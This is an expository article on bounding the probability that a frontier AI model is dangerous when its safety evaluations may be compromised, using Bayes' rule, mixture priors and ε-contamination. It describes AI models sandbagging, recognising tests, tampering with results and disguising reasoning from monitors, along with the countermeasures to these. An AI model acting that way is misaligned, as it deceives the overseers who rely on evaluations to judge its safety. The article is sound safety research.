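# Robust Bayesian bounds on safety-case probabilities when evaluations may be compromised

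## Safety-case probabilities and how an evaluation can mislead them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in safety-critical industries developed the practice (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended it to the most capable general-purpose AI models, on the view that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

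Some safety cases attach a probability to their conclusion. For AI, much of the evidence behind that probability comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. These evaluations can mislead: a task may be broken, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a person or the model itself may tamper with the scoring. Robust Bayesian methods give an upper bound on the probability of danger that allows for such failures. Depending on the method, the assessor must supply a single estimate of the chance that the test is compromised, a set of probability distributions, a few well-supported constraints, or a limit on the number of false records. Some critics hold that the evidence doesn't support any number.

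### What the probability refers to

A figure such as "99% safe" can be part of a claim, as when a developer asserts that the yearly chance of a serious accident is at most 1%, or it can be the confidence that a claim is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, and the record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are, and it would still apply if the forecast were itself a probability of sun. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and checking safety cases, makes the same distinction. When a claim contains a number, such as a failure rate, confidence expresses how unsure the assessor is about that number.

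Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as a function of both quantities, but do not specify the function. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 1,000, and is 95% confident in the claim. If the claim is false, neither figure limits the risk, so in the worst case the overall yearly chance could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5.1%. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the argument. A developer can make a stronger claim with less confidence or a weaker claim with more, but cannot ignore either quantity.

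A figure for confidence in a safety case could help developers decide when they have done enough assurance work, compare ways of arguing for safety, and explain the risk of deployment to whoever must approve it. Carmakers and aircraft software firms have standards (ISO 26262 and DO-178C) that set how much rigour a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so each developer has to decide how much rigour is enough.

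### From sketches to company practice

In 2024 Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a hypothetical future model. The model's developers could no longer rule out that it could cause a catastrophe, or that it could undermine their tests. Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it gave no bound or target because different research results could justify very different degrees of confidence. In one sketch, the developers conclude that a malign model could not have more than an X% chance of doing serious harm without also having more than a Y% chance of being flagged, but the sketch does not give values for X and Y. Anthropic judged that none of the three sketches fully dealt with sabotage.

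That sketch does contain an idea that matters for what follows. The probability that a model is misaligned and causes a catastrophe equals the probability that it is misaligned times the probability of catastrophe if it is. Nobody has a good way to estimate the first factor, so the sketch assumes the model is misaligned and tries to bound the second. This makes the result less precise, but the conclusion doesn't depend on being right about the model's motives.

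In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) used a similar decomposition for scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They multiplied three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that an unacceptable outcome follows if it does. They offered the formula as a way to organize the reasoning, and warned that current methods would very likely produce miscalibrated numbers, meaning that outcomes rated at 1% would not occur about 1% of the time.

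Two years later, safety cases had begun to govern real training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, since new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its new control system requires an approved safety case for any task in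 which a model acts as an agent, the Russian-language outlet The Insider reported in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

A safety case can be approved without being justified. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised the September guidelines as far better than existing practice but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, went further, arguing that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the cases will rest on unprincipled judgement. This objection is strongest against whole safety cases, which must combine many separate doubts. A single claim that rests on a single evaluation is easier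 to analyse and already shows where the problem arises.

### Bayes' rule and a running example

Take the claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability, say the ability to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. Let D stand for the hypothesis that the model does have it. The assessor begins with a prior, the probability of D before seeing the test result. The assessor also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis: how probable the observed result would be if D were true, and how probable if D were false. Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior, the probability of D given the result:

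P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(pass | D) × P(D) + P(pass | not D) × P(not D)]

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the probability that the model is dangerous and passes, and the denominator is the probability that it passes.

The example needs three numbers, chosen here for illustration:

- The prior probability of danger, P(D), is 0.10.
- A safe model passes with probability 0.95.
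- A dangerous model passes with probability 0.02.

Suppose a model has a 0.10 prior probability of being unsafe, and that unsafe models pass the evaluation with probability 0.02 and safe models with probability 0.95. The probability that the model is unsafe and passes is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, and the probability that it is safe and passes is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If the model passes, the posterior probability that it is unsafe is therefore 0.002/0.857, or 0.23%.

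Of 10,000 such models, 1,000 are dangerous and 9,000 are safe. The test passes 20 of the dangerous models and 8,550 of the safe ones, so 20 of the 8,570 that pass are dangerous. The assessor's initial odds of danger were 1 to 9. A safe model is 47.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one (0.95/0.02), so a pass lowers the odds of danger by that factor, to 1 to 427.5. A failed test would have raised the probability of danger to about 69%.

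The 0.23% is a statement of confidence. It leaves the assessor 99.77% sure of the claim that the model lacks the capability, and it is silent about how often a model with the capability would do harm. The prior and the two pass rates together form the base model: the single prior and likelihood that the assessor would use if the pipeline were trusted. (The term is statistical here and has nothing to do with the "base model" of machine learning, a network before its final training.)

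### Three ways for a dangerous model to pass

The evaluation pipeline is everything between the model and the reported result: tasks, test environment, elicitation, graders, logs and analysis. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that evaluators use to try to draw out a model's best performance. A compromise (C) is any state of the pipeline in which a dangerous model can pass because of error, tampering or the model recognizing that it is being tested.

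Here, a model passes a capability evaluation if it fails the tasks. Almost anything that makes the tasks harder to complete makes the model look safer, so honest mistakes in the evaluation pipeline do not cancel out as random noise would.

**Honest error** can occur at every stage of an evaluation. Balesni and colleagues break a capability evaluation into four steps, though evaluators seldom make all four explicit. Evaluators map the capabilities that a harmful outcome would require and how these depend on one another, write tasks to measure them, run the tasks to estimate the probability that the model has each one, and combine the estimates into an overall probability. The map may omit a capability that nobody foresaw. The tasks may cover only part of the map, or may differ too much from real use for the results to carry over. For example, some capabilities might appear only when a system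 interacts with millions of people and other AI systems.

The test environment may lack a working tool. Elicitation may be weak, which is a particular problem because techniques improve quickly. A model that failed in March may succeed in June with better prompting and no further training. A model may also refuse the task. The hypothetical developers in Anthropic's sketches therefore read the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model was trying, and fine-tune it on the evaluation wherever they can. A grader may also reject correct answers, and an analyst may report an average that hides the one task on which the model succeeded. Running the test more often does not fix these faults, because a broken tool, for example, produces the same wrong answer each time, and repetition only narrows the statistical error bar around it.

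**Behaviour that changes under test** is harder to find, because the tasks can be sound and the logs accurate while the score is still a poor measure of what the model would do in use. For capability claims, the most important case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then usually focus on harm from intended use and set adversarial use aside. This approach is poorly suited to sandbagging, because the adversary is the model itself, which is inside the boundary.

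According to Balesni and colleagues, a developer can answer the worry about sandbagging by arguing that the model is incapable of it, that monitoring would have revealed it, or that countermeasures prevented it. The incapacity argument becomes circular when the evaluation is meant to measure the capabilities that sandbagging requires. Monitoring works while a model reasons in readable text, but fails if the model can disguise that reasoning or do without it. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as reported by The Indian Express, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block a run. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade the monitors.

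The main countermeasure to sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible performance on closely similar tasks. A model trained to do well on those should find it very hard to feign incompetence on the rest. But the examples must come from a source at least as capable as the model at full effort, and they must suit the way the model works best. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that can solve physics problems by derivation or simulation, and is much better at simulation. Fine-tuning it only on derivations would steer it towards its weaker method, and the evaluators would underestimate what it can do even if it wasn't sandbagging.

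Anthropic's interpretability sketch proposes a more direct check, in which developers run the evaluation twice. They would alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if it believed it was in unmonitored use in the first run, and as if it believed the opposite in the second. A clearly better score in the unmonitored condition would suggest sandbagging. Anthropic concedes that this interference may put the model into such an unusual state that it notices, or behaves differently for an unrelated reason.

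**Tampering** makes the record an assessor reads differ from what the model did. AI systems have more opportunity to tamper as developers hand them parts of the evaluation pipeline. Anthropic's list of threats includes a model that gives misleading summaries of experimental results, and a model that undermines the evaluations it is used to score so that an unsafe model, possibly a version of itself, passes. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's guidelines include write-once storage for its agents' transcripts. This protects a record after it is made, but does not help if a score was false when it was entered.

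Developers, as well as models, can make an evaluation misleading. Balesni and colleagues note that a developer might train a system to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, since a low rating can be in the developer's interest. They treat this possibility as out of scope, but an outside assessor would have to consider it.

Unlike a broken tool, test recognition and tampering can both require skill from the model. A weak model is less able to do either, so the chance of compromise may be higher when the model is dangerous. Anthropic calls the resulting problem recursive, because a model with the abilities and inclinations that developers want to measure could sabotage the evaluations they would ordinarily use to measure them.

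### Where the 0.23% comes from

Each kind of compromise acts on the same entry in the running example. The assessor has put down 0.02 for the probability that a dangerous model passes. If the pipeline lets more of them through, the true figure is higher, and the posterior rises with it:

| Probability that a dangerous model passes | Probability of danger after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.23% |
| 0.05 | 0.58% |
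| 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

In the last row, dangerous and safe models pass equally often, so the result leaves the assessor's probability that the model is dangerous at the prior of 10%. If a sandbagging model always passed, a pass would raise that probability slightly, to 10.5%.

Halving the pass rate of safe models, from 0.95 to 0.475, only doubles the answer, to 0.47%, and a developer would soon notice if more than half of all safe models failed the test. Doubling the prior to 0.20 gives 0.52%. The prior is open to dispute, but the assessor stated it before the test, and no fault in the pipeline can change it. The 0.02, however, is a claim about the pipeline itself. If that claim is false, the result won't show it, because a pass from a compromised pipeline looks the same as a pass from a sound one.

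An evaluator could try to measure the 0.02 by running the pipeline on models known to be dangerous and counting the misses. If the trials are independent, supporting a miss rate of at most 2% with 95% confidence would take 149 dangerous models with no misses, because 149 is the smallest n for which 0.98^n is below 0.05. Running 149 tasks on one model would not be enough, because if that model is sandbagging, it may sandbag on all of them.

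The models used in the trials would also have to resemble the model under assessment. Anthropic's sketches include an exercise of this type, in which one team trains models to misbehave without being caught and another team tries to catch them using the full set of safety procedures. Anthropic notes that such models are difficult to make, so the collection may lack variety; that repeated rounds can tune the procedures to the collection; and that misalignment in a real model may arise by some other route. A perfect score over 149 trials would support the 0.02 figure for models like those the first team knew how to build. Someone would still have to judge, on other evidence, whether it holds for the model under assessment.

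## One prior with an explicit probability that the evaluation is compromised

The 0.23% in the running example holds only if the pipeline works as the assessor thinks it does. The most direct way to allow for doubt is to treat compromise as one more hypothesis, give it a probability, and apply Bayes' rule as before. The assessor still has a single probability distribution, which now covers the state of both the pipeline and the model.

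This approach needs no mathematics beyond the rule already in use. It produces one number, which a decision-maker can multiply by the size of the harm to get an expected loss, whereas a range leaves open which end to act on. Later evidence about the pipeline, such as an audit, can be added to the same calculation. A further advantage is that the assessor has to write down which models are likely to have a compromised pipeline, an assumption that matters more than the overall probability of compromise.

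### An estimate and the argument behind it

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the general form. They ask what a reader should believe after seeing a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and arguments that look watertight have hidden flaws far more often than one time in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

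P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so nobody can object to it as such. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure, and the first term hardly matters. (The 5.1% worst case worked out earlier for a developer's claim came from the same formula, with P(X | not A) set to 1.)

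A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found about 6 retractions per 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Papers can also be badly wrong without being retracted. Ord and colleagues also list errors in hospital drug doses, published statistics and spreadsheets, and take their main test case from particle physics. A safety analysis for the RHIC collider at Brookhaven put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the estimated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a real flaw in the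 argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, which any living observer would see however large the risk.

When a risk estimate is tiny, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument behind it tends to raise the estimate, even though flawed arguments in general could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. The same applies to the 0.23% in the running example.

Ord and colleagues address honest mistakes and set deliberate fraud aside in a footnote. An assessor of AI evaluations can't set tampering aside, because it is the kind of flaw most likely to be correlated with the system being dangerous.

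### The update after a pass

Assume that the pipeline is compromised with probability 0.05, and that a compromised pipeline always reports a pass. A clean pipeline has the base model's error rates. The assessor must still decide how to divide the 0.05 between dangerous and safe models.

Suppose that compromise is independent of danger. A broken tool in the test environment would have this effect: every model fails the tasks, so every model passes the evaluation. The pass rates become:

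- P(pass | D) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069
- P(pass | not D) = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9525

With the prior of 0.10, P(D | pass) = 0.0069 ÷ (0.0069 + 0.85725), or 0.80%.

Now suppose the same 0.05 probability of compromise falls entirely on dangerous models, as it would if only they had the skill to defeat the test. Dangerous models make up a tenth of the total, so their compromise rate is δ = P(C | D) = 0.05 ÷ 0.10 = 0.5. A dangerous model then passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.51. A safe model still passes with probability 0.95, so P(D | pass) = 0.051 ÷ (0.051 + 0.855), or 5.6%.

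Of 10,000 models, 500 have a compromised pipeline. If compromise is independent of danger, 50 of the 500 are dangerous, and 69 dangerous models pass in total. If all 500 are dangerous, 510 dangerous models pass, about seven times as many, even though the overall chance of compromise is the same.

The formula of Ord and colleagues shows where the difference arises. After a pass, it reads:

P(D | pass) = P(D | pass, C) × P(C | pass) + P(D | pass, not C) × P(not C | pass)

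In the independent case, a pass from a compromised pipeline carries no information, so P(D | pass, C) equals the prior, 10%. In the danger-dependent case, P(D | pass, C) is 100%, because no safe model has a compromised pipeline. The weights in this formula are the probabilities, after the pass, that the pipeline is or is not compromised. They differ slightly from the assessor's initial 5% and 95%.

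Improving the test helps little. Suppose a clean pipeline caught every dangerous model, reducing the 0.02 to zero, while still passing 95% of safe models. The probability of danger after a pass would fall from 0.80% to 0.58% in the independent case, and from 5.6% to 5.5% in the danger-dependent one. Better detection cannot lower these figures further, because all the remaining risk comes from compromised evaluations.

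### Why a pass can multiply the odds of safety by at most 1/δ

The floors are instances of a general limit, which takes only a few lines to prove. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × P(pass | not D) ÷ P(pass | D)

The numerator of the last fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1. The denominator, P(pass | D), is at least δ, because a dangerous model has a compromised pipeline with probability δ and a compromised pipeline always produces a pass. The fraction is therefore at most 1/δ.

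In the independent case δ is 0.05, so the odds of safety can rise by at most a factor of 20. When δ is 0.5, they can at most double, from 9:1 to 18:1. Reducing the probability of danger from 10% to 0.1% would require the odds of safety to rise 111-fold, which no test could achieve unless δ were at most about 0.9%.

The forum essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an informal version of this bound, in which an argument trusted at 99% can lower a probability by at most a factor of 100. This is a good rule of thumb when flaws are unrelated to the conclusion. A pipeline trusted at 95% would then allow a factor of 20, as in the independent case. But if all of the 5% of compromised cases involve dangerous models, the same trust allows only a factor of 2. The rule should use the probability that the pipeline is compromised *if the model is dangerous*, which can be much larger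 than the overall probability, especially when danger is rare.

More tests on the same pipeline do not raise the ceiling. If a compromised pipeline passes a dangerous model every time, the probability that the model passes all n tests is still at least δ, so the same proof applies. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an extreme version from software engineering. If test outcomes are perfectly correlated, a program that fails slightly more than one demand in 10,000 has an almost 0.9999 chance of passing every test, whether the assessor runs ten or a million.

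A second pipeline can help, provided it doesn't fail for the same reasons. Suppose two pipelines each have δ = 0.5 and, for a dangerous model, are compromised independently. The ceiling then rises from 2 to 4, and two passes reduce the probability of danger to 3.1%. Ord and colleagues make the same point about arguments, praising a later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for giving three arguments in sequence, each of which matters only if those before it fail. Independence is hard to achieve in AI evaluations. A model that can recognise one test may well recognise the other, in which case the ceiling stays near 2.

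Evidence about the pipeline itself can lower the probability of danger further. Suppose that an audit would detect a compromise four times in five and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger after a pass drops from 5.6% to 1.3% by Bayes' rule. An advantage of the single distribution is that the assessor doesn't need a separate theory of how to weigh audits.

### What passes reveal about the pipeline

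A single pass barely raises the probability of compromise, so it does little to expose a bad pipeline. In the independent case, P(C | pass) = 0.05 ÷ 0.86415, so the probability rises from 5% to 5.8%. If compromise occurs only with dangerous models, it rises to 5.5%.

About 86% of models would pass a clean evaluation, so the assessor expects a pass anyway, which is why successful tampering leaves no conflict in the data.

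A long run of passes can be weaker evidence of safety than a short one if the evaluation may be compromised. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse evidence from a process with a hidden failure state shared by all the measurements. In one example, a police identity parade, they assume from experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of parades are biased, so that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Eventually each additional witness who agrees *lowers* it, because memory is unreliable and perfect agreement among many people is more likely in a biased parade than in a fair one. Even if only one parade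 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

The running example behaves in the same way if the evaluators repeat the test and a clean pipeline makes its errors independently each time:

| Passes in a row | Probability of compromise (independent case) | Probability of danger (independent case) | Probability of danger (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.80% | 5.6% |
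| 2 | 6.1% | 0.61% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 0.89% | 8.5% |
| 50 | 43% | 4.3% | 42% |
| 100 | 91% | 9.1% | 90% |

A safe model on a clean pipeline should fail about one test in twenty, so a hundred straight passes are strong evidence of compromise. If compromise is independent of danger, the probability of danger then returns towards the prior, because results from a compromised pipeline give no information about the model. If only dangerous models have a compromised pipeline, the probability of danger approaches 1. With δ = 0.5, the second pass already raises it slightly, and after fourteen passes it is higher than before any test. Gunn and colleagues show the same dependence in an example about the origin of Roman pots. If 80% of the pots that spoil the test are British, a long enough run of identical results takes the probability of British origin to 80%.

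So a mixture can sometimes detect compromise, but only because safe models sometimes fail clean tests at random. If they never failed, the probability of compromise would stay at about 5.5% however many passes came in. It would also stay low if the failures came from lasting quirks, so that a safe model that passed once would always pass. A capable model could also avoid detection by failing a test now and then. To use this effect, an assessor needs a good measurement of how often safe models fail and some reason to think that the model under test couldn't imitate that failure rate.

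The 1/δ ceiling also depends on the assumption that a compromised pipeline passes everything. Suppose instead that it still catches dangerous models, independently from test to test, and does so more often than safe models fail a clean test (here, more than 5% of the time). Enough passes will then exceed the ceiling. Gunn and colleagues find this pattern too, with confidence first dropping as the failure state becomes more probable, then recovering as weak evidence from the faulty test accumulates.

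### Model averaging and the distribution nobody knows

Statisticians have a general version of this approach. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, criticises the common practice of searching the data for one best model and then proceeding as if it were known to be true. He recommends a list of rival structures, S₁, S₂ and so on, each with a prior probability. The forecast of an unknown y is a weighted average over the list:

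P(y | data) = P(S₁ | data) × P(y | data, S₁) + P(S₂ | data) × P(y | data, S₂) + …

The clean and compromised pipelines are the two models under consideration. Draper advises adding a rival model if it would keep a substantial probability after the data and its predictions differ a lot from those of the favoured model. Compromise meets both conditions, because its probability is still more than 5% after a pass, and it changes the probability of danger from a fraction of a percent to 10% or 100%. Draper also cites Cromwell's rule, that a possibility with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the evidence. An assessor who uses only the base model has given compromise a probability of zero, which no audit finding could raise.

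Draper's best-known example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986 because cold rubber seals failed. Engineers had records of seal erosion from 23 earlier flights, none launched below 53°F, and the forecast for launch morning was 31°F. Draper fitted six structures to these records. Five were almost indistinguishable over the temperatures already flown, yet their average estimates of the probability of erosion at 31°F ranged from 54% to 97%. The records discredited only the sixth, which assumed that temperature had no effect. An earlier analysis that used a single structure had given a 90% interval of 50% to 100% for that probability, and averaging over structures widened it to 33% to 100%.

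Evaluations pose the same difficulty, since structures that agree on all the recorded data can disagree about the case that matters. Suppose an assessor can't decide whether compromise is independent of danger or falls wholly on dangerous models, and gives each view a probability of one half. After a pass, the averaged probability of danger is 3.3%, and the two views have probabilities of about 49% and 51%, so the pass is almost no evidence about which is right. If the assessor had given the danger-dependent view a weight of only 10%, the averaged probability of danger would be 1.3%. The result therefore depends on the assessor's prior opinion. In the published discussion of Draper's paper, A. P. Grieve recommended showing conclusions as a function of prior beliefs about the models, which here would mean a curve against δ instead of a single figure.

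The main objection to using one prior is that the assessor must invent the distribution under compromise: how often a broken pipeline reports a pass, and which models have a broken pipeline. Ord and colleagues concede that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate. In their collider example, they grant for the sake of argument that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and suppose a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they see no basis for claiming that it is. Draper considers setting aside some probability for an unspecified "other", but writes that the problem of how much to set aside and where to put it "has no solution."

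More data won't settle the choice of model either. Draper points out that the space of possible models for just ten yes-or-no observations has more than a thousand dimensions, and that the number of dimensions grows much faster than the evidence that could tell the models apart. A developer who wants the answer to be 0.80% can therefore assume independence, and a pass will not contradict that assumption. Salako and Zhao agree with Draper that doubtful assumptions call for a larger model, but object that his averages are not guaranteed to be conservative.

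The usual reply is that every method needs judgements like these. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares the risks of AI with those of the *Challenger* launch, argues that risk management always relies on contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion, and must do so when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Even rough numbers can be useful. Ord and colleagues apply their argument to their own paper by supposing a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take risk reports at face value. The remaining 10% chance that they are right would still raise the one-in-a-billion estimate about a hundredfold.

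The reply works against anyone who would leave compromise out, because that amounts to giving it a probability of zero, the strongest assumption they could make. It is less convincing against someone who wants to assume less. An assessor may be able to defend a 5% limit on compromise without knowing how it divides between safe and dangerous models. In the running example, if the overall rate is exactly 5%, the probability that a model that passed is dangerous can be anywhere from 0.23%, if every compromised pipeline belongs to a safe model, to 5.6%, if every one belongs to a dangerous model. With a single prior, the assessor has to pick one point in that range, but a set of priors allows them to report the upper end.

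## Epsilon-contamination as a set of priors around a base prior

One simple set of priors keeps the base prior for most of the weight and leaves the rest open. Statisticians call it the ε-contamination class (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) and write it as

Γ = {(1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q in Q}

Here π₀ is the base prior, q is another distribution, called the contamination, and Q is the set of contaminations the assessor is willing to consider. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe ε as the amount of error in π₀ that the assessor thinks possible. Each q gives one prior, which Bayes' rule turns into a posterior. The assessor reports the lowest and highest posterior probabilities of the claim at issue. The highest posterior probability of danger is called the upper posterior probability.

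In the running example, with ε = 0.05 and no restriction on q, the prior probability of danger ranges from 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.145.

### From bad data to bad priors

The word "contamination" comes from robust statistics. Peter Huber used it in the 1960s to describe data in which most observations follow the distribution the statistician assumed, but a fraction ε come from another source, such as a faulty instrument. The statistician assumes nothing about that source. A good estimator should remain reasonably accurate when ε is small.

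Huber applied the idea to priors in 1973, according to the short history in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval* (Sivaganesan, 1993). He allowed q to be any distribution. Berger and Berliner added narrower choices of Q and a way to pick one prior from the class. Sivaganesan's history credits the statistician I. J. Good with the more general view that vague prior knowledge calls for a class of priors. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) traces the robust Bayesian viewpoint to Huber and George Box, working independently.

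ε-contamination began as a way to handle bad data and was later applied to bad priors. Both uses are current. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), for example, uses the class to make decisions when the data may be contaminated. An assessor of AI evaluations mostly worries about the data, and much of what follows depends on whether ε is applied to the data or to the prior.

### How the class differs from a mixture

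The formula has the same form as the mixture of clean and compromised pipelines, but in a mixture the assessor knows q. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the base prior is worthless, and in that case assigns danger a probability of 0.5, which fixes q. The probability of danger becomes 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.12, and a pass lowers it to 0.29%. This single number depends on the choice of 0.5. With the class, the assessor looks at the extremes over the possible q's instead of averaging over them.

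In the class, ε is an upper limit on contamination rather than an estimate of it, as it is in a single mixture, because when Q contains every distribution, q may equal π₀ or lie close to it, so the set includes every smaller amount of contamination. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* proves that the class can equivalently be defined as all distributions that give every event at least (1 − ε) times its base probability. At ε = 0.05, no event can lose more than a twentieth of its base probability. Caprio (2024), in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets*, gives the lower probability of an event A as (1 − ε)P₀(A) unless A is certain. The upper probability is therefore (1 − ε)P₀(A) + ε.

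### Deriving the bounds

These are probabilities before any evidence. To get the bounds after evidence x, write P₀ for probabilities under the base model, and let A be the event of interest. The contamination adds some probability to the outcomes in which x occurs. Call the part that falls inside A s, and the part that falls outside A t. Then

P(A | x) = [(1 − ε)P₀(A and x) + εs] ÷ [(1 − ε)P₀(x) + εs + εt]

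The term t appears only in the denominator, so contamination outside A can only lower the result. The term s appears in both places, and adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 raises it. To make the posterior as high as possible, an adversary would therefore put all of q inside A, on whichever state there makes x most probable. Let L(A) be that highest likelihood. The upper bound is

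upper P(A | x) = [(1 − ε)P₀(A and x) + εL(A)] ÷ [(1 − ε)P₀(x) + εL(A)]

For the lower bound the adversary does the reverse, and puts all of q on the state *outside* A with the highest likelihood:

lower P(A | x) = (1 − ε)P₀(A and x) ÷ [(1 − ε)P₀(x) + εL(not A)]

These are Huber's 1973 results, which *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (Al-Labadi and Evans, 2015) states and proves in a slightly different form. The bounds are exact, so no choice of q could push the posterior further. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) describes the geometry behind them. When there are finitely many states, every contaminated distribution is a weighted average of those that put all of ε on one state, so an assessor with four states to consider needs to check only four contaminations.

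### Contaminating the prior alone

The usual application, prior contamination, lets beliefs about the model vary and takes the test's error rates as known. In the running example only one state lies inside D, and its likelihood is the probability that a dangerous model passes, 0.02. With ε = 0.05:

upper P(D | pass) = (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.857 + 0.05 × 0.02) = 0.0029 ÷ 0.81515 = 0.36%

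The lower bound is 0.22%, and the base model's answer was 0.23%. Sivaganesan explains that assessors customarily take a small range to mean that plausible changes in the prior do not matter. By that standard, the 0.23% looks robust.

It is solid, as far as the prior goes. The difficulty is how the range came to be so narrow. Al-Labadi and Evans show that the posterior under a contaminated prior is again a mixture, and that the weight on the contamination changes with the data. The new weight is

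εm(q) ÷ [(1 − ε)P₀(x) + εm(q)]

where m(q) is the probability that q gave to the evidence. The worst q in the example is "the model is certainly dangerous", and someone who believed that while trusting the test would have expected a pass with probability only 0.02. The base model gave a pass 0.857. Once the model passes, the weight on the contamination falls from 5% to 0.12%.

Had the model failed, the same q would have given that result probability 0.98, against 0.143 under the base model. Its weight would have risen to 27%, and the probability of danger would have ranged from 67% to 77%. Al-Labadi and Evans tie this pattern to prior-data conflict, which occurs when the truth appears to lie in a region where the prior put little probability. The inferences they study are effectively robust to the prior when there is no such conflict, but may not be when there is. Sivaganesan gives a numerical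 example with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 and ε = 0.1. The posterior probability of a nominal 95% interval ranges from 94.5% to 95.1% when the observation is 1, but from 86.1% to 96.3% when the observation is 3, which is much less expected under the prior.

A conflict check is sensible protection against a bad prior, but not against a compromised pipeline, because the pipeline produces the pass the assessor already expected and the check finds no conflict.

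### Contaminating the test result as well

The alternative is joint contamination, which applies ε to the model's state and the test result together. There are four possible outcomes, and the base model gives each a probability:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| Safe | 0.855 | 0.045 |

The assessor keeps 95% of this table and lets the other 5% fall on the four outcomes in any way at all. The derivation above still works if each "state" is now one of the four cells. The worst contamination puts everything on "dangerous and passes". Given that cell, a pass is certain, so L(D) is 1 instead of 0.02:

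upper P(D | pass) = (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05) ÷ (0.95 × 0.857 + 0.05) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.86415 = 6.0%

That is 17 times the bound from prior contamination, with the same ε and the same formula. The lower bound is still 0.22%.

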